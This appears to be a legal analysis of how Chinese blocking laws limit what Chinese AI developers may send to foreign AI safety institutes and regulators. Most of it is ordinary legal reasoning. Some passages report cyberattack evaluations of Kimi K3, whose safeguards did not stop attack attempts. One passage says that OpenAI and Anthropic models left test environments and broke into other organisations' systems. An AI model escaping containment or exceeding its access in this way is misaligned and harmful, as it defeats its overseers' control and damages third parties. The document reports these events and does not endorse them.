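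China can refuse a request if the conduct would not be a crime under Chinese law. This could matter if a foreign country made it an offence to hide a dangerous flaw in an AI model and China had no equivalent. China can also refuse if the offence is political or purely military, if it is already dealing with the same crime, or if the evidence has no substantial connection with the case. The Ministry of Justice can also reject outright a request that plainly harms China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A competent authority that is willing to help may still set conditions, such as confidentiality, and require a written promise to observe them.

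Under the law, a witness must agree in writing to be interviewed. If the witness testifies by video or audio recording, a Chinese official attends, and the recording must stop if it harms Chinese sovereignty, security or the public interest. Reed Smith (2019) compared the law with China's older ban on taking depositions (sworn interviews) on the mainland for a foreign court without approval, which officials reportedly seldom grant. A foreign investigator probably could not arrange a quick call with an engineer.

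The process usually takes around six months to a year, according to practitioners whom Liao cites, and some cases last several years. Their experience predates the 2024 provisions, which set a time limit for each stage. For an ordinary request, the authority that receives it has 45 days, the competent authority another 45 and the agency that collects the evidence 90. The results then go back through the first two bodies, which have another 45 days each. The full allowance is 270 days, or about nine months, so the new limits seem to formalise the old pace more than speed it up. Urgent or especially significant matters have a 30-day limit at each body, and emergency freezing of assets has 15 days. "Major and complicated" cases have no fixed limit, and a hacking case that involved a leading Chinese AI model could well be one of them.

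### A request sent directly to the company

If a foreign investigator emails the developer directly, Article 13 of the 2024 provisions (not Article 13 of the law) requires the developer to report the request to the Review Office in writing within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the situation and attach the legal documents the developer received or other proof. The Office consults the member authorities, and if they want a formal request, the responsible Chinese authority asks the foreign state to make one.

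Reporting does not give the company permission to answer. CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025), an article by lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng, explains that the company must withhold the evidence if the Office decides against assistance, the foreign state never makes the formal request, or Chinese authorities reject it. The company must then decide for itself what to tell the foreign authority, and bears any penalty foreign law imposes for withholding the evidence. The lawyers offer a model reply, in which the company regrets that it cannot help, cites the criminal assistance law, refers the investigator to official channels and promises to cooperate once China consents.

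Liao lists no time limit for the Office's response to such a report. A developer could meet its own 30-day deadline and still be unable to give the investigator an answer months later.

It is not entirely clear whose requests trigger the duty to report. Liao's English article translates the provision as covering requests from "foreign entities, organizations, or individuals", but the Chinese version quotes it as referring only to a foreign state. Liao nonetheless thinks that a Chinese bank would have to report a request from a foreign party's lawyer to freeze an account in a criminal matter. Both wordings cover a government institute, which is part of a foreign state, so the difference matters more for private testing companies.

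### Evidence the company wants to send

A company may want to give evidence to a foreign authority because it is a victim of the crime, has records that clear it of suspicion, or hopes for lenient treatment in return for reporting its own wrongdoing. Ropes & Gray warned in 2019 that a multinational could lose a favourable settlement if the law prevented it from telling US prosecutors everything it had found in its Chinese business.

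Article 14 of the 2024 provisions deals with this case. It covers evidence that a company or individual volunteers to protect its "rights and interests or other purposes", so a developer that wanted to help foreign police out of public spirit could presumably apply too. The application must include:

- the applicant's identity, the basic facts of the case, the scope and content of the evidence, and the reasons for providing it;
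- the opinion of the applicant's industry regulator, if it has one;
- a statement that the evidence complies with the laws on state secrets, data security and personal information, and with any contractual duty of confidentiality;
- an explanation of what the evidence is for, how the recipient will use it, and what will keep it confidential and secure;
- any other material the application requires.

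The Review Office has 60 days to decide after accepting an application, according to CTILS. It can take longer if the case is complex or other authorities need to give their views. Getting the regulator's opinion may take even longer, because the applicant needs it before filing, when the 60-day limit does not yet apply. For an AI developer, more than one regulator might qualify, and none has an obvious reason to act quickly.

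Liao identifies two weaknesses in this procedure. The provisions set no standard for deciding whether evidence may leave China, so the Office will probably judge each case on its facts. They also give a refused applicant no means of appeal. An applicant could explain why a set of logs was harmless and still be refused without learning why.

### Approval replaces the ordinary export procedures

Electronic evidence is also data, so exporting a large set of user logs might normally require a CAC security assessment. When Liao wrote in July 2024, it was unclear whether a company needed this as well as the Review Office's approval. A year later CTILS reported, citing the views of the CAC and the Ministry of Justice, that the Review Office's approval is enough, even where the amount or type of data would otherwise trigger the CAC's procedures. By contrast, civil evidence that a company volunteers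 now follows the ordinary export procedures.

The replacement does not help a company that the Review Office has refused. CTILS considers it contrary to the law's purpose to take the same evidence to the CAC instead, or to disguise the transfer as an ordinary export to an affiliate or a foreign lawyer. The data laws still matter to the substance of the decision, because the applicant must explain how the evidence complies with them.

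It is less certain whether the Ministry of Justice's approval, given through the Review Office, also satisfies Article 36. That article requires approval for a transfer of stored data to a foreign law enforcement body, which plainly includes a prosecutor. It would make little sense for another authority to punish a transfer under Article 36 after the Ministry had approved it, but an applicant would be safer if the approval mentioned both laws.

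### Penalties for a breach

The criminal assistance law sets no penalty for breaking Article 4. In the text on China Daily, the supplementary provisions directly follow the chapter on the transfer of prisoners, with no chapter on legal liability between them. The 2024 provisions did not add a penalty either.

Liao expects officials to use other laws, mainly Article 48 of the Data Security Law, and thinks criminal liability is also possible. This would work for most documents and logs, but less well for an engineer who answered a detective's questions by telephone, because CTILS does not regard testimony as data until someone records it. Article 4 clearly forbids that conversation, but it is hard to identify a fine that would apply to it.

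Legislators may be starting to close this gap for one type of crime. Article 26 of the draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law, which was in circulation in August 2026, repeats both bans for foreign corruption investigations and adds that violators will face legal liability, though it specifies no amount. It also goes further than Article 4 by barring the provision of evidence to foreign organisations and individuals as well as states. The article would apply to a developer if foreign investigators suspected bribery, but not because of anything its model did.

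### When an AI matter becomes criminal

CTILS suggests two ways to tell whether a foreign request is criminal. One is to check whether the sender is a criminal investigator or prosecutor in its own country. The other is to check whether the request mentions a criminal investigation, a prosecution or particular charges. The lawyers admit that the distinction can be difficult in practice, because some requests come from administrative investigations and legal systems use different terms. They do not discuss AI, so the examples that follow are inferences from the tests and the wording of the law.

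In the easiest case, someone uses a Chinese company's chatbot to break into a hospital's network in Ohio, and the FBI asks the company for the account's logs. The request comes from a criminal investigator and concerns a crime, so the company must report it to the Review Office within 30 days and hold on to the logs. If the company wanted to hand them over to show that its safeguards had worked, it would have to apply for approval.

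A prosecutor might also investigate the developer, for example on suspicion that it lied to investors about its safety tests. The test results would then be evidence in a criminal case, although the company created them as routine engineering records. Before the investigation, the company could have sent the same results to an academic conference without raising any question under Article 4.

An institute that helps the police is a harder case because the two tests give different results. In the Ohio case, the FBI might ask CAISI to find out how the attacker got past the chatbot's safeguards, and CAISI might then write to the developer. CAISI is not a criminal investigator, but its letter would seek material for a criminal investigation. The wording of Article 4 favours treating the letter as a request in a criminal matter, because the ban covers evidence given to a foreign state and makes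 no exception for technical agencies. The developer might not know about the FBI's role if the letter left it out, so it would be sensible to ask the institute in writing whether any police force or prosecutor had requested the information or expected to receive it.

### Why a routine safety evaluation is different

A routine safety evaluation tests what a model can do and how reliably its safeguards work. It involves no suspect, alleged offence or charge, so it is not an activity in a criminal case, even if it tests whether the model could help someone commit a crime. An institute would struggle to complete a formal request under the law, because it would have to state the nature of the case, the people involved and the applicable legal provisions.

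Li and colleagues, who are lawyers, believe that the law does not apply when a foreign company investigates possible corruption in its Chinese business on its own initiative. They add that the company may need approval to give its findings to a foreign criminal authority. By the same reasoning, a developer can test its model, write up the results and discuss them with an institute without involving the Review Office, provided no criminal case is behind the exchange. The developer would still need to consider Articles 36 and 41 separately.

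If a foreign prosecutor later asks for test records that the developer still holds in China, Article 4 applies to that transfer, whatever the original purpose of the tests. It would also apply if the institute asked further questions on the prosecutor's behalf.

If the institute already has the results abroad and passes them to the police itself, the developer has a good argument that it has done nothing new. Article 4 binds people in China and foreigners who act there, so it does not bind an official who forwards a file between two offices in Washington. Article 18 requires a foreign state to get Chinese consent before it uses evidence in a different case, but it covers only evidence that the state obtained through criminal assistance. It would not cover results that a developer shared for a safety study.

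The argument depends on what the developer knew when it sent the results. CTILS maintains that the criminal assistance law applies whenever an export's true purpose is to serve a foreign criminal proceeding, however the company labels it. A developer that sent its results in March and first heard of an investigation in September would have a strong case, especially if it had a letter from the institute describing the study. If police had already contacted the developer in February, officials in Beijing would have good reason to doubt that the March transfer was only about safety.

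## Whether an AI safety institute is a "judicial or law enforcement body"

A safety evaluation unconnected to a criminal case falls outside the criminal assistance law, but Articles 36 and 41 still apply if the institute requesting data is a "foreign judicial or law enforcement body". Both articles use the same Chinese phrase, 外国司法或者执法机构, and neither law defines it. A developer therefore has to judge whether an institute qualifies from the wording, how officials and lawyers have treated other foreign bodies, and the institute's legal powers.

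### What the words include and leave out

The Chinese word for "judicial", 司法 (*sifa*), refers to courts and often to prosecutors. AI safety institutes do not decide cases or bring charges, so the argument is mostly about 执法 (*zhifa*), literally "carrying out the law". This term is wider than its usual translation, "law enforcement", which makes English readers think of the police. It also covers a market inspector fining a restaurant or an environmental official checking a factory's chimneys. In late 2018, the State Council's general office issued guidance on administrative enforcement that lists inspections and licensing alongside penalties. A foreign agency with no police powers could therefore fall under Article 36 if it had legal authority to inspect or punish companies.

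The phrase must also exclude some foreign government bodies, such as a national library, which few people would call a law enforcement body in either language. Article 38 of the Data Security Law uses "state organs" (国家机关) for government bodies in general, and Article 4 of the criminal assistance law bans giving evidence to "a foreign state". The legislators could have used either expression in Article 36 but chose a narrower one.

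The word for "foreign", 外国, literally means "foreign country". The European Union is not a country, so a developer could argue that the European Commission falls outside both articles. Chinese officials would probably reject this argument, because it would mean that Article 36 covered the police of each member state but not the institution that enforces EU law in all of them. Decree 835 also refers to foreign states, yet it still became an issue in the dispute over the EU's demands for Nuctech's data.

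### Powers, purpose and parent ministry

The simplest test is whether a foreign body's own law allows it to investigate people or companies, penalise them or judge their cases. This "powers reading" fits *zhifa* closely, and a developer can usually apply it by reading a statute or a founding document. It also explains why the two articles do not require an existing case. An agency that can impose fines may want test scores for research this year and use them against the developer next year, and nobody in China can stop it once the data has left. However, a foreign government could get around the powers reading by having a technical office with no such powers collect the data and pass it to an agency that has them.

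That gap is the main reason to look at purpose instead. On the "purpose reading", an institute counts if it is acting for enforcement in the particular case, or if it will pass the data to people who enforce the law. The lawyers at Jingtian & Gongcheng also look at an export's true purpose when they apply the criminal assistance law. But the bans in Articles 36 and 41 depend on the recipient, so a police force could hardly avoid them by saying it wanted the data only for research. Purpose works better as a reason to include an institute that is collecting data for the police. Even then, the purpose reading may be hard for a developer to apply, because the developer may not know who will read the data after the institute does.

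Under the broadest view, the "ministry reading", an institute counts as a "judicial or law enforcement body" if it belongs to a ministry that enforces the law. An office inside a ministry is often not a separate legal entity, so sending it a file legally means sending the file to the ministry, and the minister can usually order the staff to share it. Officials in Beijing cannot check whether a foreign ministry keeps its testers apart from its investigators, and because the Data Security Law is partly about national security, they have some reason to assume that it does not.

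The ministry reading would cover too much. NIST, the American standards agency, compares measurements with laboratories around the world, including Chinese ones. If NIST counted as a law enforcement body because it belongs to the Commerce Department, a Chinese laboratory would need approval to send it the results of a comparison of kilogram weights. Nearly every ministry enforces something, so the words "judicial or law enforcement" would exclude very little.

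### Courts, securities regulators and arbitral tribunals

JD Supra reports general agreement that the phrase includes foreign courts, police forces and securities authorities such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC is the most useful example for an AI developer because it investigates companies and seeks civil penalties against them but cannot send anyone to prison. If it counts, *zhifa* in Article 36 extends to civil regulators.

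The SEC also does a lot of non-enforcement work, such as receiving companies' annual reports. The lawyers at Global Law Office nonetheless gave filing financial information with the SEC as an example of a transfer that needs approval. If they are right, a body with enforcement powers is still a law enforcement body when it does routine work. That result follows from the powers reading but not from the purpose reading. However, this is only the opinion of practising lawyers, and no Chinese authority appears to have confirmed it.

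Opinions differ on whether Articles 36 and 41 cover arbitral tribunals, the private panels that companies choose to settle a dispute instead of going to court. The main arbitration institutions in Hong Kong, Singapore and London are limited companies independent of government, and some lawyers conclude that the articles do not cover tribunals. According to JD Supra, Chinese government departments disagree with each other, and a single department is sometimes inconsistent. In a case from about autumn 2022, the Ministry of Justice considered a tribunal a "foreign judicial body" and required approval for giving it important data.

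One unpublished decision about one tribunal is weak evidence, but it is the closest thing to an official view on a recipient whose status is unclear. The ministry evidently looked past the tribunal's private legal form to the job it does. This fits the reading based on a body's powers, because a tribunal's award binds the parties and courts in most countries will enforce it. The reading based on a body's parent ministry cannot explain the result, because a tribunal has none. An institute's test report binds nobody, so a developer could cite the decision to argue that an institute is not a judicial or law enforcement body. The developer would be unwise, however, to rely on an institute's description of itself as a research body, since the tribunal's private status made no difference.

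Foreign legislators are another doubtful case. In September 2026, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot received questions, apparently from the US congressman Ro Khanna, about the safety of AI systems that can improve themselves (Barbu, 2026, *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*). A single member of Congress cannot fine a company or force it to answer, so Khanna is not a law enforcement body on the powers reading. A congressional committee would be a closer case because it can issue subpoenas, although it cannot impose penalties itself.

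These cases favour using the powers reading as the basic test and considering purpose to catch a body that collects data on an enforcer's behalf. The ministry reading has the least support in the text and the known cases, but an official worried about a particular foreign government might still prefer it.

Giving data to a recipient that is not a "judicial or law enforcement body" can still get a developer into trouble under other rules. China's internet regulator is reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). Anthropic is a private American company with no public powers, so the investigation is unlikely to depend on Article 36.

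### CAISI and the US Commerce Department

CAISI cannot compel anyone to give it information. Its parent agency, NIST, is not a regulator, and CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. If a body's powers determine whether it is a law enforcement body, CAISI is not one. A Chinese developer could then send it test scores without approval under Article 36, although the ordinary export procedures might still apply.

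Under the ministry reading, the answer is the opposite, and outside the EU that answer is most plausible for CAISI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls, has its own investigators and can impose fines. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, an AI developer in Beijing, to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. The department also acts against American developers. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the department on national security grounds. A Chinese official may see little difference between giving data to CAISI and giving it to the department that issues such orders.

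On the purpose reading, whether CAISI counts as a judicial or law enforcement body depends on what it asks. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it told the centre to evaluate the AI systems of American adversaries as well as American ones, and to work with other agencies, including the defence and homeland security departments and the intelligence services. If CAISI asks how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the answer would be of little use in an export control case, but if it asks which chips the developer used for training, the answer could show that somebody had smuggled American chips into China. A careful developer would treat the question about chips as an enforcement question, even if it came from a scientist.

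Congress could also change CAISI's position. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill provides for civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A board that could seek such penalties would be a law enforcement body under the powers reading. If CAISI became the board's testing arm, a developer could no longer treat it as a purely technical body, even if its work stayed the same.

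### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the British government set it up in November 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. No Act of Parliament appears to give the institute power to demand information, enter premises or impose fines, and it tests models by agreement with their developers. Under the powers reading, it therefore has the same status as CAISI.

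The UK institute's parent department does less enforcement than the US Commerce Department, but it does some. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, the technology secretary can order telecoms companies to remove equipment made by suppliers that the government considers a security risk. The government has used this power against Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and a Chinese official who favoured the ministry reading could cite that case.

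The institute's links with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, matter more. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on research into crime and security. This research might measure how much a model could help a fraudster, without reference to any suspect. The purpose reading would probably not cover it, even though the results might benefit police policy. That reading would be more likely to cover a request for the logs of a particular user whom the police suspected of fraud, and such a request would also raise the question of criminal assistance.

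Institutes may also share data with each other. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). A Chinese developer that gives test records to the British institute should therefore ask whether the American one will see them. The answer could determine whether the blocking rules apply, in the view of an official who regards the US Commerce Department, but not the British department, as an enforcement body.

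### Korea and Singapore

Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides a legal basis for the institute but gives the Ministry of Science and ICT the power to investigate companies. The ministry can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

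The Korean institute's statutory basis does not make it a law enforcement body, because the statute gives the coercive powers to the ministry. The institute would be harder to classify if the ministry asked its engineers to help with an investigation. The same engineers who might have run a voluntary test with a Chinese developer a month earlier would then be collecting evidence for a ministry that can fine the developer. Under the purpose reading, the blocking rules would cover the investigation but not the test.

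Singapore's institute is the easiest case. In 2024 the government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, a university research group that has no power over companies and does not report directly to a ministry. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a regulator, provides some of the centre's funding, but that does not make the centre part of the regulator. On any of the three readings, a Chinese developer could make a good argument that it needs no approval to send the centre ordinary test results.

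Even Singapore's centre might pass data on. The American, British, Korean and Singaporean institutes belong to an international network that also includes the European Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Such a network probably shares mostly test methods, not developers' files. But if a developer knew that a Singaporean researcher intended to forward its incident records to the Commission, giving the researcher those records would count, under the purpose reading, as giving them to an enforcer.

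### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office both tests models and enforces the law. Through the Office, the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models itself instead of leaving them to national authorities. The duties of companies that provide these models began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. As Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. They therefore cover developers based in China.

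The main powers are in four articles of the AI Act, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, summarises:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have others do so, and require the provider to give access.
- Article 93 lets it order a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
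- Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a provider for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, refusing access to a model, or breaking the Act's other rules. Before giving an order under Article 93, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding, so a conversation with the AI Office about safety measures may lead to a legal obligation even if nobody is fined.

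Under the powers reading, the Office is a law enforcement body because it can investigate companies and its investigations can lead to penalties. It also qualifies under the ministry reading, since the Commission enforces EU competition law as well. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September 2026 that "The AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

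Chinese writers already use the word *zhifa* for the Office's work. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the business daily Yicai, applies it to the Office's new powers over model providers and describes fines under Article 101 as administrative penalties. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (虎嗅网, 2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, calls the Office's first requests for information the first confirmed *zhifa* action since the powers took effect. An official interpreting Article 36 would probably start from the same ordinary usage, although journalists and commentators do not decide what a statute means.

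The best argument for excluding some of the Office's work comes from Article 92. It allows evaluations both to check whether a provider has complied with the Act and to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause across the EU. A systemic-risk evaluation could resemble CAISI's work and start without any suspected breach. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's supervision was "very cooperative" until August 2026. On the purpose reading, a scientific exchange with the Office might therefore need no approval.

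The comparison with the SEC weighs against this argument. If a routine filing with the SEC needs approval, a friendly scientific exchange with the AI Office probably does too. The Office could also use what it learned from an evaluation to support an order or a fine. The Act gives the power to fine to the Commission rather than the Office, but this matters little because the Office is part of the Commission and supervises model providers on its behalf. CAISI's position is different because its only connection with export control investigators is that they work for the same department.

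The date of a transfer may matter, because the Commission could not use these powers against a model provider before 2 August 2026. On the powers reading, a Chinese developer that answered an informal question before then could reasonably argue that the Office was not yet a law enforcement body for this purpose. Even then the argument was not very safe, because the Commission already had enforcement powers in other fields. It was no longer available for answers sent from that date.

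Whether the model has been released matters less. 虎嗅网 notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Office may therefore be unable to demand information about a Chinese developer's unreleased model. But it would still be a law enforcement body, so a developer that volunteered the information would still be giving data to one.

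### The first requests for information

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mills gives the date as 1 September, but Mätzler's firm deals with the Office for providers and is the better source. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

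Virkkunen described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they used outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

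CAISI, the UK institute and the EU AI Office could all ask a company the same safety questions, and an engineer in China might give each of them the same answers. Only the AI Office could fine the company for a misleading answer, so the same document may need Chinese approval if it goes to the AI Office but not if it goes to the UK institute.

Whether a request is "simple" may matter to a developer that needs time, because in EU competition law a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request but not for ignoring it. If the request is made by formal decision, the company can be fined for either. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered and can fine the company if it still does not reply. Stan describes the new powers as stricter, with refusal itself a ground for a fine. On either account,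 the request comes from a body with enforcement powers, so a developer cannot avoid Article 36 by arguing that the first request was only "simple".

No published report appears to name a Chinese developer among the recipients. Virkkunen did not identify the companies, and 虎嗅网 reports that they came from different regions and that the Commission had not published the full list. The same commentary lists OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, but Cornelißen writes that the Commission had not said whether either company received a formal request. Press lists of recipients are therefore not very reliable.

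Chinese developers may have been among them, though the evidence is circumstantial. The requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office, according to a report that Cornelißen cites. Virkkunen said that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Chinese developers had also kept some distance from Brussels. In early August, none of the main Chinese model makers was among the roughly 190 signatories of the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, according to an earlier commentary on 虎嗅网.

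The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic show how quickly safety questions can lead to enforcement. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission later asked them how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Chinese developer would find it hard to convince its own government that answers to such questions were of purely scientific interest.

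Chinese companies may not get this warning from commentary on the AI Act. 虎嗅网 advises them to build compliance into the whole process of training and testing a model instead of waiting for regulators to act, but it does not mention Article 36. A company that followed this advice and answered the AI Office fully and promptly from records in Hangzhou could break Chinese law while complying with European law.

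### The institutes compared

The table applies the three readings to a request for ordinary safety test results stored in China. The last three columns are inferences from the wording and the comparable cases. "Yes" means the institute would be a law enforcement body, so the developer would need approval.

| Institute | Legal powers | Parent body | Possible onward sharing | Powers reading | Purpose reading | Ministry reading |
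|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | None to compel answers; relies on voluntary agreements | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Export control, defence, homeland security and intelligence officials | No | Only if the results are for an investigation, such as an export control case | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statutory powers apparent; relies on agreements | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Home Office; CAISI | No | Only if the results are for police or another enforcer | Arguably yes |
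| Korea's AI Safety Institute | Basis in statute, but the ministry holds the investigation powers | State-funded research institute linked to the Ministry of Science and ICT | The ministry | No | Only if the institute is helping the ministry investigate | Arguably yes |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | None | Nanyang Technological University | Other institutes in the international network | No | Only if it plans to pass the results to an enforcer | Probably no |
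| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access; the Commission can restrict or recall models and impose fines | European Commission | Other Commission departments | Yes | Usually yes; arguable for purely scientific work | Yes |

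## Which AI safety information the rules would reach

Even if Chinese officials decided that an AI safety institute is a foreign judicial or law enforcement body, the institute could learn a good deal about a Chinese model without anyone needing approval. Articles 36 and 41 apply only when somebody provides the institute with data stored in China, so the result depends on what the information is, where the copy is stored and who provides it. The table applies those conditions to eight kinds of information. Its last column is inferred from the articles' wording, because no Chinese authority appears to have applied either article to AI material.

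| Information | Is it a record? | Stored in China? | Who provides it, and to whom | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights and papers | Yes | The original usually; the public copy often not | The developer, to everyone | Probably not |
| Answers from a model used from abroad | Yes, once the model produces them | Depends on the servers | The developer's service, to an account holder | Unclear; more likely for a special account |
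| Unpublished weights on servers in China | Yes | Yes | The developer, to the institute | Yes |
| Internal test results | Yes | Usually | The developer, to the institute | Yes |
| Incident records | Yes | Only if the developer has them there | The developer, to the institute | Yes, for records in China |
| Chat logs with personal information | Yes | Depends on the service | The developer, to the institute | Yes, under both articles, for logs in China |
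| Spoken answers by staff | Not until someone records them | Only if a recording or source file is there | An employee, to the institute | Unclear; likely if the employee reads from a file |
| Copies held by a foreign subsidiary or cloud provider | Yes | No | The subsidiary or provider, to the institute | Usually not, unless the copy went abroad for the institute |

### Published weights and papers

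A model's weights (its trained parameters) are files of numbers, so they count as data. But an institute can obtain published weights without the developer's help, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how. Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly known as Zhipu, published the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without using Z.ai's service.

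CAISI also used documents that Z.ai had published. It ran its mathematics tests with a prompt written by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt. It repeated two of the company's published tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI lists only its own tests and Z.ai's published results as sources for its findings, so nothing suggests that Z.ai's staff took part.

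CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models since 2025, and NIST announced the first evaluation that September. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) again ran a published model on cloud servers and compared its results with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, put it about eight months behind. CAISI could therefore check the developer's claims without seeing any internal records.

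The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also did not use the developers' own services when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

### Whether publishing to the world counts as providing

These evaluations would need approval only if publishing a model counted as providing it to everyone who downloads it, including foreign officials. The Data Security Law distinguishes between providing data and disclosing it, which favours the developer, but an official could reply that Chinese developers know foreign officials will download their models. For example, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot, after its release in November 2025, so Moonshot could expect CAISI to evaluate its next model too.

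If that knowledge were enough, every Chinese company would need approval before publishing model weights. This would conflict with government policy, since the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a November 2026 report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese developers have published many models since Article 36 took effect, with no known penalty.

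The developer's argument is weaker when only one reader is likely to find the publication. If an institute asks for a report on attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and the developer posts it the next day at an unlisted web address and sends the institute the link, an official could fairly call that a private transfer. The same is true of a page that opens only for approved visitors, because the developer has chosen who can read it.

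An engineer in Hangzhou who emails an institute a public report from the company's own server has technically provided data stored in China. Officials would have little reason to pursue this, since the institute could have downloaded the same file. The engineer can avoid the problem by sending a link to the public page instead.

### The Kimi K3 evaluation

The joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to classify because the institutes published their first results before the model's weights were due. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The first results came out on 23 July, according to NIST.

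The tests measured how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One test, ExploitBench, requires a model to write a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

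The institutes do not explain how they got access, but they write that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a selection of their tests. That limit would be odd if they had run the weights on their own machines, so they probably used a service that Moonshot or a partner operated. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot sells access through an API. The institutes could have opened an ordinary customer account or made a private arrangement with the company.

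There is no public sign that Moonshot took part. In July, AISI planned to test Kimi K3 the same way as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once the weights were out, which would not have required Moonshot's help. The list of posts on AISI's blog through late October 2026 mentions work with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but not with any Chinese developer. It also includes no second evaluation of Kimi K3, although Moonshot has since published the weights.

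CAISI's mandate also allows it to work without the developer. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists evaluations of "adversary" systems as a separate task from making voluntary agreements with companies. All of this evidence is circumstantial, and Moonshot may have known more than appears on the institutes' pages.

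American developers have given the institutes much more. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI let the institutes examine their systems in depth. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the institutes tested the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, which for a closed model normally requires the developer's cooperation.

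### Whether using a model from abroad counts as providing

If the institutes used Moonshot's service, they sent questions to a model and received answers, but the weights were not transferred. Each answer is a record because it is text in electronic form. Article 36 could apply only if the servers were in China, and a company that sells to foreign customers may well use servers elsewhere.

For servers in China, the closest comparison is the car industry's draft guide, which counts remote access as an export. But that guide is about data that already exists, and a model's answer to a new question does not exist until the institute asks, even if the service then saves a copy. A developer could argue that it was providing a service and that Article 36 covers only data it had already stored. An official could reply that the law sets no minimum storage period.

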